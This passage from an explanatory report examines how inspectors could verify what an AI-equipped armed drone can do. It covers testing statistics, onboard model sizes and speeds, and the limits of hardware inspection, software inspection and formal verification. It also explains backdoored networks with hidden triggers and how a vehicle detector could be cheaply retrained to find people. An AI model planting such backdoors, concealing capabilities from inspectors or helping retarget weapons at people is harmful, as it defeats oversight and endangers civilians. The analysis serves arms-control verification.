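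The ministry requires developers to define the AI's operating context, which engineers call an operational design domain. For the example drone, this might be dry weather, day or night, over open country, at distances of up to 330 m. Developers must set performance targets for that context and show that the AI meets them, with more confidence where failure would do more harm. The ministry accepts that AI will make some errors even inside this context and cannot be relied on outside it, so it also requires limits on where, when or for what functions the AI operates.

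There is no numerical scale for how dependable a system must be. The people responsible for the risk decide whether the evidence is adequate, so two of them could reasonably ask for different amounts of testing on the same drone.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policies, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

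Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A lawyer could answer the last question for a rifle mostly from its accuracy and range. For the version of the drone that chooses which vehicles to attack, the lawyer also needs to know how often it confuses a military truck with a civilian lorry. The reliability of the legal review therefore depends on the quality of the engineers' test data.

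In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets "in some or all circumstances" as requiring a state to consider a weapon's normal or expected use. The state need not foresee every misuse, since people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Under this reading, a reviewer would not normally examine whether the example drone could hunt people after retraining, unless the military planned to use it that way.

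Article 36 prescribes no review method, creates no body to check the results and does not require states to publish them. For counter-drone weapons, Pete Hegseth's September memo sets a target of completing reviews within 10 days of reviewers having the required information, according to ExecutiveGov. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the memo with corrections, so the details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to read a complete file on a familiar jammer, but it leaves little time to commission new trials of an unfamiliar recognition system.

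### How testers measure target recognition

Testers start with a test set, a collection of pictures in which people have marked what is really there. The developers must not have used any of these pictures in training. Careful testers assign whole flights, places and vehicles to either training or testing, rather than dividing up individual pictures, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If one frame goes into training and the next into the test, the detector may score well by memorising that particular truck on that particular road.

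They also decide in advance what counts as a correct detection. Under a common rule, the overlap between the detector's rectangle and the true one must be at least half of the total area the two cover. If both rectangles are 10 pixels square and the detector's is 3 pixels too far to the right, they overlap on 70 of the 130 pixels they cover, or 54%, which passes. If it is 4 pixels too far, they overlap on 60 of 140, or 43%, which fails.

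A confusion matrix then shows what the detector reported for each kind of object. The figures below are invented. They cover three of the example drone's eight classes, plus civilian lorries, which the drone should ignore.

| Actually present | Reported as tank | Reported as armoured carrier | Reported as military truck | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks | 97 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 armoured carriers | 3 | 94 | 1 | 2 |
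| 100 military trucks | 0 | 1 | 94 | 5 |
| 100 civilian lorries | 0 | 0 | 12 | 88 |

The detector correctly labels 285 of the 300 military vehicles (95 percent). That figure excludes the errors most likely to kill civilians, which are the 12 misclassified lorries in the last row. Mistaking a carrier for a tank matters much less, because both are military vehicles.

The share of reports that are correct also depends on how common military trucks are in the traffic. In this test, the detector reported 107 military trucks and was right about 94 of them, or 88 percent. If the drone then patrols a highway with 50 civilian lorries for every military truck, then for every 100 military trucks it will report 94 correctly and also flag about 600 of the 5,000 lorries. Only about 14 percent of its truck reports will be correct, even though the detector has not changed. An operator who has to reject six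 reports out of seven may start rejecting them carelessly or stop paying attention to the correct ones.

Testers count false alarms on empty ground separately, usually per frame, per hour or per square kilometre. At 30 frames a second, a 20-minute flight produces 36,000 frames, so a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 frames would give the operator between three and four. Raising the score threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real vehicles. Testers should therefore fix the threshold before the trial and use the same one in service.

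These results hold only for conditions like those in the test. In a thermal image, a truck with a cold engine looks very different from one that has just stopped. Around dawn and dusk, a vehicle can be nearly the same temperature as the ground beneath it, so it almost disappears from the image. Viewing angle, rain, camouflage and decoys also affect the results.

Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave an example of this in December 2021, which Defense One reported. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. When the Air Force gave the program data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, though its confidence scores suggested about 90 percent. These are round figures from a talk, not a test report, and they don't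 show which change caused the errors, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The false confidence is more troubling than the errors, because an operator would have had no warning that the program was unreliable on the new data.

Reusing test results raises the same problem. In his memo, Hegseth tells approvers to rely on clearances and results from other services or agencies when commanders face the same threat, which avoids repeating identical trials. But a base in the desert and a base in a city full of birds and hobby aircraft can face the same model of enemy drone. Approvers would need to compare the surroundings as well as the threat before relying on the earlier results.

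### What 300 trials without an error establish

Suppose the example drone classifies 300 vehicles in a row correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since a detector that errs once in a thousand times will often get through 300 trials unharmed. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

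(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. With no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free trials and 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

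Independent trials are hard to get. Ten seconds of video of one truck contains 300 frames, but those frames are closer to one trial than to 300. Even if the pictures come from 30 flights, the weather and the vehicle may hardly change within a flight. If each flight amounts to one trial, the bound is about 9.5 percent.

The bound also applies only to the whole mixture of vehicles in the test. If 300 trials are spread evenly over eight classes, each class gets about 37, and 37 trials without a failure give a bound of nearly 8 percent. A commander who cares mainly about one type of vehicle therefore has much weaker evidence than the overall bound suggests. If every trial took place in summer, the test gives no bound for snow.

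For tasks outside the test, the result is not even weak evidence. Take two drones that are equally accurate on vehicles, one of which can also find people. Each has the same chance of passing:

P(300 correct, if it can find people) = P(300 correct, if it cannot) = (1 − p)^300

A verifier who thought before the vehicle trial that there was a 20 percent chance the drone could find people should still think so afterwards. More vehicle trials wouldn't help, because the results would be equally likely whether or not the drone could find people. The results could shift the estimate slightly if detectors that can also find people tended to be better or worse at recognising vehicles. But that would be indirect evidence about the kind of network inside the drone, and testing whether it can find people would be far more informative.

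### Whether anyone can test a learning system enough

Critics of AI in weapons often object that nobody can test a learning system exhaustively, and the arithmetic supports them. There are about 10^789,000 possible pictures of 640 by 512 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Nearly all of those would be meaningless speckle, but realistic conditions multiply quickly too. Eight vehicle classes, twelve viewing angles, ten distances, six kinds of weather and four seasons make 23,040 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take almost seven million trials.

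Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all. Engineers handle this by reading the code. If a program compares a speed with a limit of 50, they can test a few values on either side and reason about the rest. A neural network has no such rule to read, and changing a picture so slightly that a person would barely notice can alter its answer. The British ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a learning system, so it puts more weight on testing.

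Defenders of the approval process reply that officials need enough evidence for a bounded use, not complete knowledge. Armies have always accepted missiles without firing them in every possible wind. The British requirement for a defined operating context follows this reasoning, and the standard in the American directive is "sufficient confidence", not certainty. If the example drone will only attack vehicles in open country in dry weather, testers can leave out snow and cities, but the military then has to keep the drone out of both.

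This is a good reply as long as the bounds hold, which is difficult in war because the enemy can change the conditions. An opponent who learns that the detector has trouble with trucks under wet netting will use it to hide them. The Department of Defense requires tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the tricks they think of. A drone also has to recognise that it has left its tested conditions, and the Air Force program's misplaced confidence suggests that it can fail badly at this. The British ministry requires developers to define and demonstrate a suitable response to unexpected inputs that they could reasonably foresee, but acknowledges that developers are unlikely to identify all of these inputs.

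Testers can make recognition manageable by limiting the places, weather and targets for which they vouch. Verifiers checking capability scope cannot limit their work this way, because they need to find out what else the drone can do, and undeclared tasks are by definition outside any limits set in advance.

### Where the reviews reach beyond the declared task

The American, British and Article 36 reviews all assess whether a weapon does its intended job lawfully and reliably. The British ministry explains in its cover note that compliance depends on how an AI system does something, not on what it does, so the ministry keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. The range of things a drone can do therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it complies.

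Some requirements extend beyond a system's expected use. The ministry requires an assessment of the effects on people for every mode and level of autonomy the system has. If the example drone had a hidden mode for striking without confirmation, assessors would have to consider it, but they could do so only if they knew it existed. An ability that appears only after retraining is not a mode, so the requirement does not cover it. The American analysis of unexpected behaviour has a similar limit, because testers will notice only what the drone does during their trials. A detector with no output for people will never detect a person in those trials, even when people walk past the camera.

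The American rules on interference give officials a better reason to examine what a drone's computer could run. Testing before fielding must match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". To judge those consequences, officials need some idea of what an intruder could make the drone do, including things its owner never would. The worst case may be an attack on the wrong truck if the drone can only recognise vehicles, but it is an attack on a crowd if the computer could also run a detector for people. The directive does not spell out this reasoning, and a reviewer could meet the requirement by showing that the radio link is hard to break into. A reviewer who followed the reasoning would want to know what an intruder could load into the drone's 16 GB of memory, which is mostly empty, and how fast the processor could run it.

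## What hardware inspection can and cannot show

A reviewer who wants to know what an intruder could load into the example drone can start by inspecting its hardware. The reviewer opens the casing, reads the part numbers on the chips, looks them up in the makers' data sheets and traces how the parts connect. Each part sets some limit on what the drone can do.

| Part | What the inspector can establish | What the drone cannot do as a result | What remains open |
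|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One thermal camera, 640 pixels across 32 degrees, and no microphone | See colour or hear speech | Which warm objects the software looks for |
| Actuators | Four motors and a firing circuit | Open a door or pick something up | Where the drone flies and what it attacks |
| Memory | 16 GB of working memory, plus any storage | Keep more than 16 GB of weights ready for use | What the weights compute |
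| Processor | Its arithmetic speed, and 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Run a very large model quickly | Which models it runs |
| Radio | Frequencies, data rate and what the receiver connects to | Exchange data faster than the link allows | Which commands the software obeys |

The drone's body sets the firmest limits, since a software update cannot add hands to a quadcopter. The camera's limits are weaker, because the drone can fly closer to whatever it needs to recognise. Under the eight-pixel rule, a drone that can recognise a tank at about 330 m could recognise a person half a metre wide at about 70 m.

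Arms inspectors have sometimes used measurements to distinguish weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI, because a memory chip looks and weighs the same whether it holds software for detecting vehicles or for detecting people.

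### How large a model the example drone could run

At one byte per parameter, the drone's detector would need half the memory it takes up as installed. A general vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, might have 7 billion parameters. Developers can shrink such a model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software also stores a scale for each small group of weights. Leaving out the scales, the two models need:

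25 million × 1 byte = 25 MB

7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

Both fit in the drone's memory at once, with more than 12 GB to spare.

The model's speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can fetch the weights. A model of this kind generates its answer one token at a time, and the processor has to read nearly all the weights again for each token. *RooflineBench* (2026), which tested language models on one of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, found that memory bandwidth held back the generation of long answers. Processing a long prompt came closer to the limit of the processor's arithmetic. On the example drone, the cap on generation is:

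100 GB/s ÷ 3.5 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second

At that rate, a ten-token answer takes about a third of a second, during which a drone flying at 54 km/h travels about 5 m.

The closest real match for this computer is Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a 16 GB module that several research groups have put in drones. In *BitNest* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model ran on it at 16 bits per weight and generated 6.0 tokens per second. The weights take up about 14 GB, so the module must have read roughly 84 GB per second. The assumed 100 GB/s is therefore realistic.

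*A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured speeds for four-bit models of three sizes on an Orin NX. The table compares these speeds with the cap at 100 GB/s.

| Parameters | Weights at four bits | Cap | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 29 tokens per second | 9 tokens per second |
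| 4 billion | 2 GB | 50 tokens per second | 16 tokens per second |
| 2 billion | 1 GB | 100 tokens per second | 31 tokens per second |

The measured speeds are a little under a third of the cap at every size. Some of the gap probably comes from unpacking four-bit weights into larger number formats before doing arithmetic with them. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) describes this overhead for the Orin family.

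Software greatly affects speed on the same hardware. Before Wu and colleagues optimised their code, the largest model took about a second per token, more than nine times as long as afterwards. Because the owner may later install faster software, an inspector should work from the cap. Even the cap assumes that the processor generates one token each time it reads the weights. In speculative decoding, a faster version of the model proposes several tokens and a more accurate version checks them together. *BitNest* reports about 9 tokens per second with a form of this method, up from 6.0 for the same model.

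### Drones that already carry such models

Nine tokens a second is too slow to steer a fast drone directly, so Wu and colleagues used a model to decide where to go about twice a second and a conventional planner to steer around obstacles more than 200 times a second. The computing and camera module weighs about 80 g. Their two drones completed 91 of 101 real tasks in places such as homes, offices, warehouses and parks. The system builds on the Qwen family of models, including one with 4 billion parameters, so the drones may have flown with a smaller model than the largest in the table.

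In one kind of task, the drones had to track a target described in an instruction, such as a person in jeans. They did this without a separate person detector, but they used colour cameras, not thermal ones.

Other groups have flown similar systems on the same computer with mixed results. In *OpenFlyV2* (2026), a model on a commercial DJI drone completed 48 of 100 flights to landmarks named in an instruction, without extra training at the test sites. In *OnFly* (2026), a quadcopter followed a pedestrian in one of four kinds of real-world task.

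The most detailed measurements of memory and power come from Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeVLN*. They ran a navigation model with 8.03 billion parameters on an Orin NX, replaying 89 recorded camera frames while the robot stood still. The weights took up 7.94 GB, nearly twice what they would if every parameter were stored at four bits, because 2.33 billion stayed at 16 bits. Total memory use peaked at 11.35 GB. The module drew 17 W on average and took 0.67 seconds per movement step. In simulation, this reduced-precision version reached its destination 57.3 percent of the time, against 57.7 percent at full precision.

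The full-precision weights, at 16.06 GB, were too large to keep in memory. The model still ran because the software read some of the weights from storage for every token, but each step took 14 seconds. A model that doesn't fit in memory may still be usable for a task that can wait, such as planning a route before take-off, so an inspector has to check storage as well as memory.

Power is not much of an obstacle either. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) reports peaks of 20 to 24 W for language models on the same module. If the example drone needs 300 W to hover and can fly for 40 minutes, a computer drawing another 17 W would shorten the flight by about two minutes.

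### Why a very small processor is a better limit

These results support a more general argument against relying on hardware to establish the limits of what a system can do. A computer that is good enough for target recognition may also be able to hold a broader model. If it can't, a radio link can give it access to computation elsewhere.

The premise about the computer is true of the example drone only because its maker installed 16 GB of memory, far more than the detector needs. If the maker had instead chosen a chip with 64 MB of memory and soldered it to the board, the detector would still fit, with some room for camera frames and intermediate results. The 7-billion-parameter model would be about 55 times too large. Reading its weights from a memory card at 100 MB/s would take 35 seconds per token, so a ten-token answer would take nearly six minutes. This is a serious objection to the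 argument, because such a chip would rule out large models in flight, whatever software the owner installed.

Somewhat larger computers can also have too little memory in practice. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* left the Jetson Orin Nano out of its experiments because vision-language models kept exhausting its memory, partly because the software needed a lot of extra memory while converting the weights.

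The usual reply is that small models keep improving, so a processor that is too small today may be large enough next year. *BitPrefill* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that ran out of memory on an 8 GB Orin Nano at 16 bits per weight. A version whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 needs about 1.58 bits per weight, or roughly 0.6 GB. It ran on the same computer at about 29 tokens per second, with the graphics processor drawing about 7 W. This model handles only text, so it couldn't guide a drone by camera. Such extreme compression also doesn't work on every model. When Jonna and colleagues rounded most of their navigation model's weights to two bits, its success rate in simulation fell to 46 percent.

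Models can also improve without shrinking. *VLA-AN* (2025) describes an earlier version of the drone system from Wu and colleagues, also built for the 16 GB Orin NX. The earlier version succeeded in 67 percent of simulated outdoor flights, and the new one in 78 percent. An inspector who examined the computer in 2025 and again a year later would have found the same module, even though the drone had become better at following instructions.

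How far this reply applies depends on how much memory the chip has. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) presents a model with 256 million parameters that both guides a drone and describes what it sees. One aim of its training was to preserve enough general ability to keep the model from becoming a narrow action classifier. The model needs 512 MB at two bytes per parameter. At 1.58 bits per parameter it would need about 51 MB, which would just fit in the 64 MB chip, but there is no evidence that it would still work at that precision. Its developers ran it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a much larger computer for which *EdgeReasoning* (2025) gives 64 GB of memory and a power limit of 15 to 60 W.

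For now, a chip with 64 MB of memory is good evidence that a drone isn't running a broad model on board, but it does little to show that the drone can't find people. A second detector with 25 million parameters, trained on people instead of vehicles, would need the same 25 MB as the original. If the two didn't fit together, the owner could replace the vehicle detector with the one for people. Small hardware limits how many things a drone can do at once, but the most worrying undeclared task may need no more computing power than the licensed one.

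### Computation over the radio link

A drone with a tiny processor can also send its pictures to a larger computer and follow the commands that come back. Jonna and colleagues say developers often run navigation models this way because the models don't fit on the robot. The robot then needs a constant connection, and every decision has to wait for the network.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, accessed over the internet. Each model received the drone's pictures and an instruction and returned a position, and the same conventional planner then flew the drone there. Gemini succeeded in 32 percent of the tasks on an outdoor test set and 43 percent on an indoor one, ChatGPT in 21 and 36 percent, and the smaller model built for drones in 78 and 93 percent. A remote model does not necessarily perform better,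 but neither commercial model had special training for flight, and an owner could train one.

The example drone's radio is already fast enough for a remote computer to steer the drone. A thermal picture of 640 by 512 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes up about 330 KB. Compressed to a tenth of that size and sent twice a second, the pictures need about 0.5 megabits per second, and the drone already sends video to its operator. A steering command of four numbers, at four bytes each, sent ten times a second, needs only 160 bytes per second. A limit on the receiver's data rate would therefore have to be extremely low to stop a remote computer from steering.

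The wiring can impose a firmer limit. If the receiver connects only to the firing circuit and carries only the operator's confirmation, nobody can steer the drone by radio, which also means nobody can call it back. If the receiver also connects to the flight controller, as it does on most drones, software determines which commands the drone follows, and the inspector cannot tell from the circuit board which ones those are.

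Sample policies from Vermeer and colleagues would ban wireless reception except from authorised sources, and allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. An inspector could check part of this in the hardware, for instance whether the radio has any electrical path to the memory that stores the programs. These rules help protect against hijacking, but they do little to limit the owner, who controls the charging station.

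Vermeer and colleagues would also require an encrypted link through which authorised people could steer a robot away from danger. The link makes sense for safety, but the owner could connect a large model to the authorised ground station. Encryption can confirm that a command came from that station, but not whether a person or a model wrote it.

An enemy can jam the link, so remote computation is less dependable in war than in a shopping centre. But the drone needs the connection only during the task.

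### Chips that become military when programmed

American export law already recognises that identical hardware can serve different purposes. Category XI(c)(1) of the Munitions List, in the eCFR, covers application-specific integrated circuits and programmable logic devices when they are programmed for military items on the list. An application-specific integrated circuit is made for one application or function. A programmable logic device has no fixed function until the buyer loads a file that sets how its circuits connect.

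A note excludes unprogrammed logic devices from the paragraph, so it does not cover blank chips that the maker of the example drone buys. It covers them once the maker programs them to process images for the armed drone. If the maker instead programs them for certain less sensitive military items, they fall under the Commerce Department's entry 3A611.f. The chips are physically the same in all three cases.

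This supports the view that hardware doesn't determine function, but it is also a practical compromise. Car makers, hospitals and telephone companies use programmable chips, so a rule based on everything a blank chip could be programmed to do would cover a large part of the electronics industry. The drafters chose to control chips by what they have been programmed to do, although the same list judges an aircraft's range by the maximum its design allows.

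The rule is hard to enforce by visual inspection. Many programmable chips lose their configuration when powered off and reload it from a separate memory chip at the next start. The military part of the product may then be a file on that memory chip, and the markings on either chip won't reveal it. Some newer chips support attestation, which means they can prove cryptographically which program they are running. By contrast, the next paragraph of the list covers circuit boards whose layout is specially designed for a military item, and an inspector can at least see the layout.

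The paragraph does not mention ordinary processors or the weights loaded into them. It would stretch the wording to treat loading a vehicle detector into a general-purpose computer as similar to programming a blank chip. Other entries, such as the one on mission computers, are more likely to cover the drone's computer.

A chip made for one function could give a verifier much stronger evidence. If the maker built the detector's weights permanently into the circuits, the owner could not replace them with weights for finding people. Most AI chips are designed to speed up neural networks in general and accept any weights that fit. Mistakes in fixed weights could also be corrected only by replacing the chip, which conflicts with the Pentagon's requirement that engineers be able to reprogram AI-equipped weapons quickly.

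### Fitting only what the task needs

Hardware inspection would be more useful if makers followed the principle of least functionality, which Vermeer and colleagues take from the cybersecurity guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A computer too small to run a large model would also make their restriction to narrow AI easier to check.

The principle works best for memory, which an inspector can compare with what the licensed software uses. Regulators would need a standard for how much spare capacity is reasonable. They could, for example, allow twice the peak memory use so that the maker can install a somewhat better detector later. A maker might still prefer the oversized module because it is cheaper than a custom board, and an official would have to decide whether the lower cost justifies it.

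The camera is harder to restrict, because a sensor that shows a truck clearly enough to recognise it also shows people at closer range. Limits on movement help only if the undeclared task needs faster or more precise movement than the licensed one. For example, a drone that can follow a truck is already fast enough to follow someone on foot.

Owners can also add parts after the inspection. A drone that carries a warhead can probably carry another 80 g, the weight of the computing and camera module that Wu and colleagues fitted. An inspector should look for empty sockets, spare connectors and unused lifting capacity, as well as the parts already there. Vermeer and colleagues recommend physical protection against tampering, which would make such additions harder but would mostly just raise the cost for an owner with a workshop and plenty of time.

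Strict limits would make a robot less useful to its owner, but for an armed drone with one declared task the loss would be fairly small. Requiring a small soldered chip would be a sensible licence condition. It can't prevent every misuse, but anyone who wanted to run a broad model would have to change the hardware or use the radio link, and an inspector can look for both.

### Compute as a measure of military risk

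If computing power were a good guide to danger, inspectors could concentrate on counting and measuring processors. Fujimoto and Benz suggested in June 2026 that this may be more realistic for military AI than for AI in general. They hypothesise that growth in computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military applications, but they offer no data and call for experiments on how computing resources affect autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the relationship held, governments could agree on limits and check them with tamper-resistant monitoring.

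They also argue that limiting only military systems would interfere less with civilian innovation. That is a reason to expect less opposition, but it is irrelevant to whether computing power predicts risk.

The hypothesis is plausible for planning and command, where a larger model might coordinate more weapons or consider more options. It looks weaker for individual drones. Retraining the example drone's detector to find people would make the drone far more dangerous to civilians without changing its memory use or the number of operations per picture. A delivery drone that follows spoken directions with a 7-billion-parameter model would use 140 times as much memory for its weights as the detector does, but it might carry only medicine.

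What an inspection shows also depends on which computing power the inspectors count. A developer may train a model in a large data centre and then install a small version in the drone. An inspector who examines the drone can measure only the processor that runs the model, not the computing power used to train it. A limit on each drone's processor would also fail to account for the number of drones, since a thousand drones with small detectors could do more damage than one with a large model.

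Researchers could test the hypothesis on drones with the same airframe, camera and weapon but different computers. They would test each drone on the same list of dangerous tasks, such as finding people, choosing targets without an operator and coordinating with other drones, and allow each the same amount of retraining. If the drones with less powerful computers could do most of these tasks, limiting processors would do little to reduce the risk. If drones could coordinate only above a certain level of computing power, a limit at that level could be worthwhile, but only for preventing coordination.

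## What software inspection can and cannot show

Measuring the example drone's computer shows how large a model it could run, but not what the installed model can do, so an inspector also has to examine the software. If the maker cooperates fully, the inspector will have the source code, the network's architecture, its training records and its weights.

### What each kind of material shows

Programmers wrote the source code, so an inspector who can program can follow it. The inspector can find out which radio commands the drone obeys, where the camera's pictures go, and whether the confirmation step is only a line in a settings file. The inspector should also build the program from the source code and compare the result with the copy on the drone, because the maker could hand over one version and install another.

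The architecture specifies the network's layers, how they connect, and the network's inputs and outputs. From it, inspectors can confirm that the example drone's detector outputs only eight scores, takes no text input, and has no stored text labels like those in a detector that accepts any label.

The training records list the maker's pictures and labels, and also the starting weights, which are easy to overlook. Developers seldom begin with random numbers, because a network that can already recognise something learns new objects faster. YOLOv8, which Scaleout used, is available with weights already trained on 80 kinds of everyday object, including people. If the example drone's maker had started from weights like these, the network could have detected people before it was trained on any pictures of tanks, and some of that ability might remain in its earlier layers.

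The weights are 25 million numbers. The inspector can count them and run the network with them, but cannot read them like code. A weight of 0.037 in the twelfth layer cannot be interpreted by itself, because its effect depends on thousands of others.

### Eight labels and the layers before them

At each place in the picture, the detector's last layer receives a list of numbers, h, from the layers before it. If the list has 256 numbers, the layer computes eight scores like this:

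score_k = w_k · h + b_k, for k = 1 to 8

Each w_k is a list of 256 weights, and b_k is a single number, so the layer has 8 × 257 = 2,056 numbers, less than 0.01 percent of the network. It produces only eight scores, none of them for a person. If a person walks into view, the detector either fails to detect them or labels them as a vehicle. An inspector can establish within minutes that this holds for every picture the camera could produce.

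The limit applies only to what the detector reports, and the inspector should check two things before relying on it. First, the names of the eight classes are only a list in the code. The maker could train the seventh score on pictures of people and call it "armoured carrier" without changing the architecture, but the training pictures or a simple test would reveal this. Second, another program on the drone could read the list h directly and look for people in it. The source code shows whether any program does so.

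Adding people as a ninth class takes another 257 numbers, or 514 bytes. An engineer runs labelled thermal pictures through the network, collects the list h for each, and adjusts the new weights until the ninth score is high when a person is present. The earlier layers can stay as they are. This works only if h differs between pictures with and without people, which training on vehicles does not guarantee.

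In 2013, Jeff Donahue and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how useful such leftover features can be with a system they called DeCAF. They took a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, froze its weights, and trained only a simple classifier on the output of one of its later layers. After training on roughly 3,000 labelled pictures, 30 for each of about a hundred kinds of object, the classifier labelled 86.9 percent of test pictures correctly.

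The example drone's detector would probably do worse than the Berkeley network. That network was trained on more than a million varied photographs, some showing the same kinds of object as the new task, while the detector was trained to recognise only eight vehicle classes. Finding a small person in a wide scene is also harder than labelling a photograph of one object. The engineer might have to retrain some earlier layers too, and correct how the detector draws rectangles around people. But the experiment suggests that adapting the detector to find people could take thousands of labelled pictures rather than millions.

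In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that foundation models, which are trained more broadly than narrow models, cost less to convert from civilian to military use. He includes research, new hardware and testing in the cost of conversion. A robot foundation model would save an engineer much of the research, but the engineer would still have to mount the weapon.

### The argument against relying on inspection alone

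The detector illustrates a more general argument:

1. A system's capability scope depends on what its weights compute over all possible inputs, and on what people can attach to them.
2. Source code and architecture do not reveal what the weights compute.
3. No existing method can read a complete list of abilities from the weights.
4. Inspection alone therefore cannot establish capability scope.

The argument leaves out training records, which show what the maker tried to teach the network but not everything it learned. The inspector can also do little to confirm that the records are complete. A detector this small would take little compute to retrain from the records, but small random differences in training usually lead to different weights, so a mismatch in the weights would prove little.

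The inspector has to consider all possible inputs because someone may choose an input on purpose. Otherwise the inspector could safely ignore most possible pictures, which are meaningless speckle. A developer can train a network to behave normally until a particular pattern appears, such as a symbol painted on a roof, and then respond differently. Engineers call this a backdoor, and an inspector who considered only ordinary scenes would miss it. The inspector can list the attachments already installed, but which future attachments count depends on how large a change the definition of scope allows.

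A model's code and architecture show the outer limits of what it can do, but its weights determine what it does within them. A detector built for eight classes, for example, cannot report a ninth or follow a typed instruction. But the same YOLOv8 code can find missile launchers with one file of weights and dogs with another. For a robot foundation model, the limits are too wide to be much use to an inspector, because the model accepts any picture and any sentence and can produce any movement the robot's joints allow.

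Whether anyone can read a full list of abilities from weights is a question about current research, and two fields bear on it.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. A single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of trials can do.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

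a = max(0, x + y − 1)

b = max(0, x − y)

score = a + b

Suppose an inspector wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b can reach 1, so a rough calculation gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x is not greater than y, b is 0 and the score is at most 1. If x is greater than y, the score is either x − y or 2x − 1, depending on whether a is 0, and neither can exceed 1. The score therefore stays below 1.5 for every input.

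Verifying a network is difficult because each "max(0, …)" unit can double the number of cases to check, so 300 units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In practice, their method could avoid splitting most units into separate cases. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks with 300 units each, built as prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

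The tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The table shows the best result on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove or refute | Settled |
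|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right across ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state, described by two to six numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Classifier with 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | The label survives slight changes to one picture | 178 of 200 |
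| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives slight changes to one picture, in anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the ones from 2017. Some of the proofs about them originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle every one in about two minutes or less. The largest network in the table is more than five times the size of the example drone's detector, so size is not the only obstacle. A proof about a picture usually covers only very small changes to it. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. That turn would shift the image on the example drone's camera by one two-hundredth of a pixel.

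Even a proof that sounds broad covers few of the possible pictures. Suppose a tool proved that the drone's detector gives the same answer when every pixel in one picture gets up to one brightness level lighter or darker. The camera has 640 × 512 = 327,680 pixels and 256 levels, so the share of all possible pictures that the proof covers is about:

(3 / 256)^327,680 ≈ 1 in 10^633,000

The safety certificates are the only problem set in the table that covers every state the system can be in, and their networks take at most six numbers as input.

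The tools also need a precise statement to prove. "This network cannot recognise people" is not precise enough, because nobody can define in brightness values which pictures contain a person. One set of competition problems avoids this difficulty by using a second network that draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to a car. The tools then check whether another network estimates that distance correctly from the drawing. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, within small ranges of the five numbers. An inspector could use a similar network that draws people, but the proof would cover only the people it can draw. The proof would also apply only to the installed weights, so it would not cover any weights trained later.

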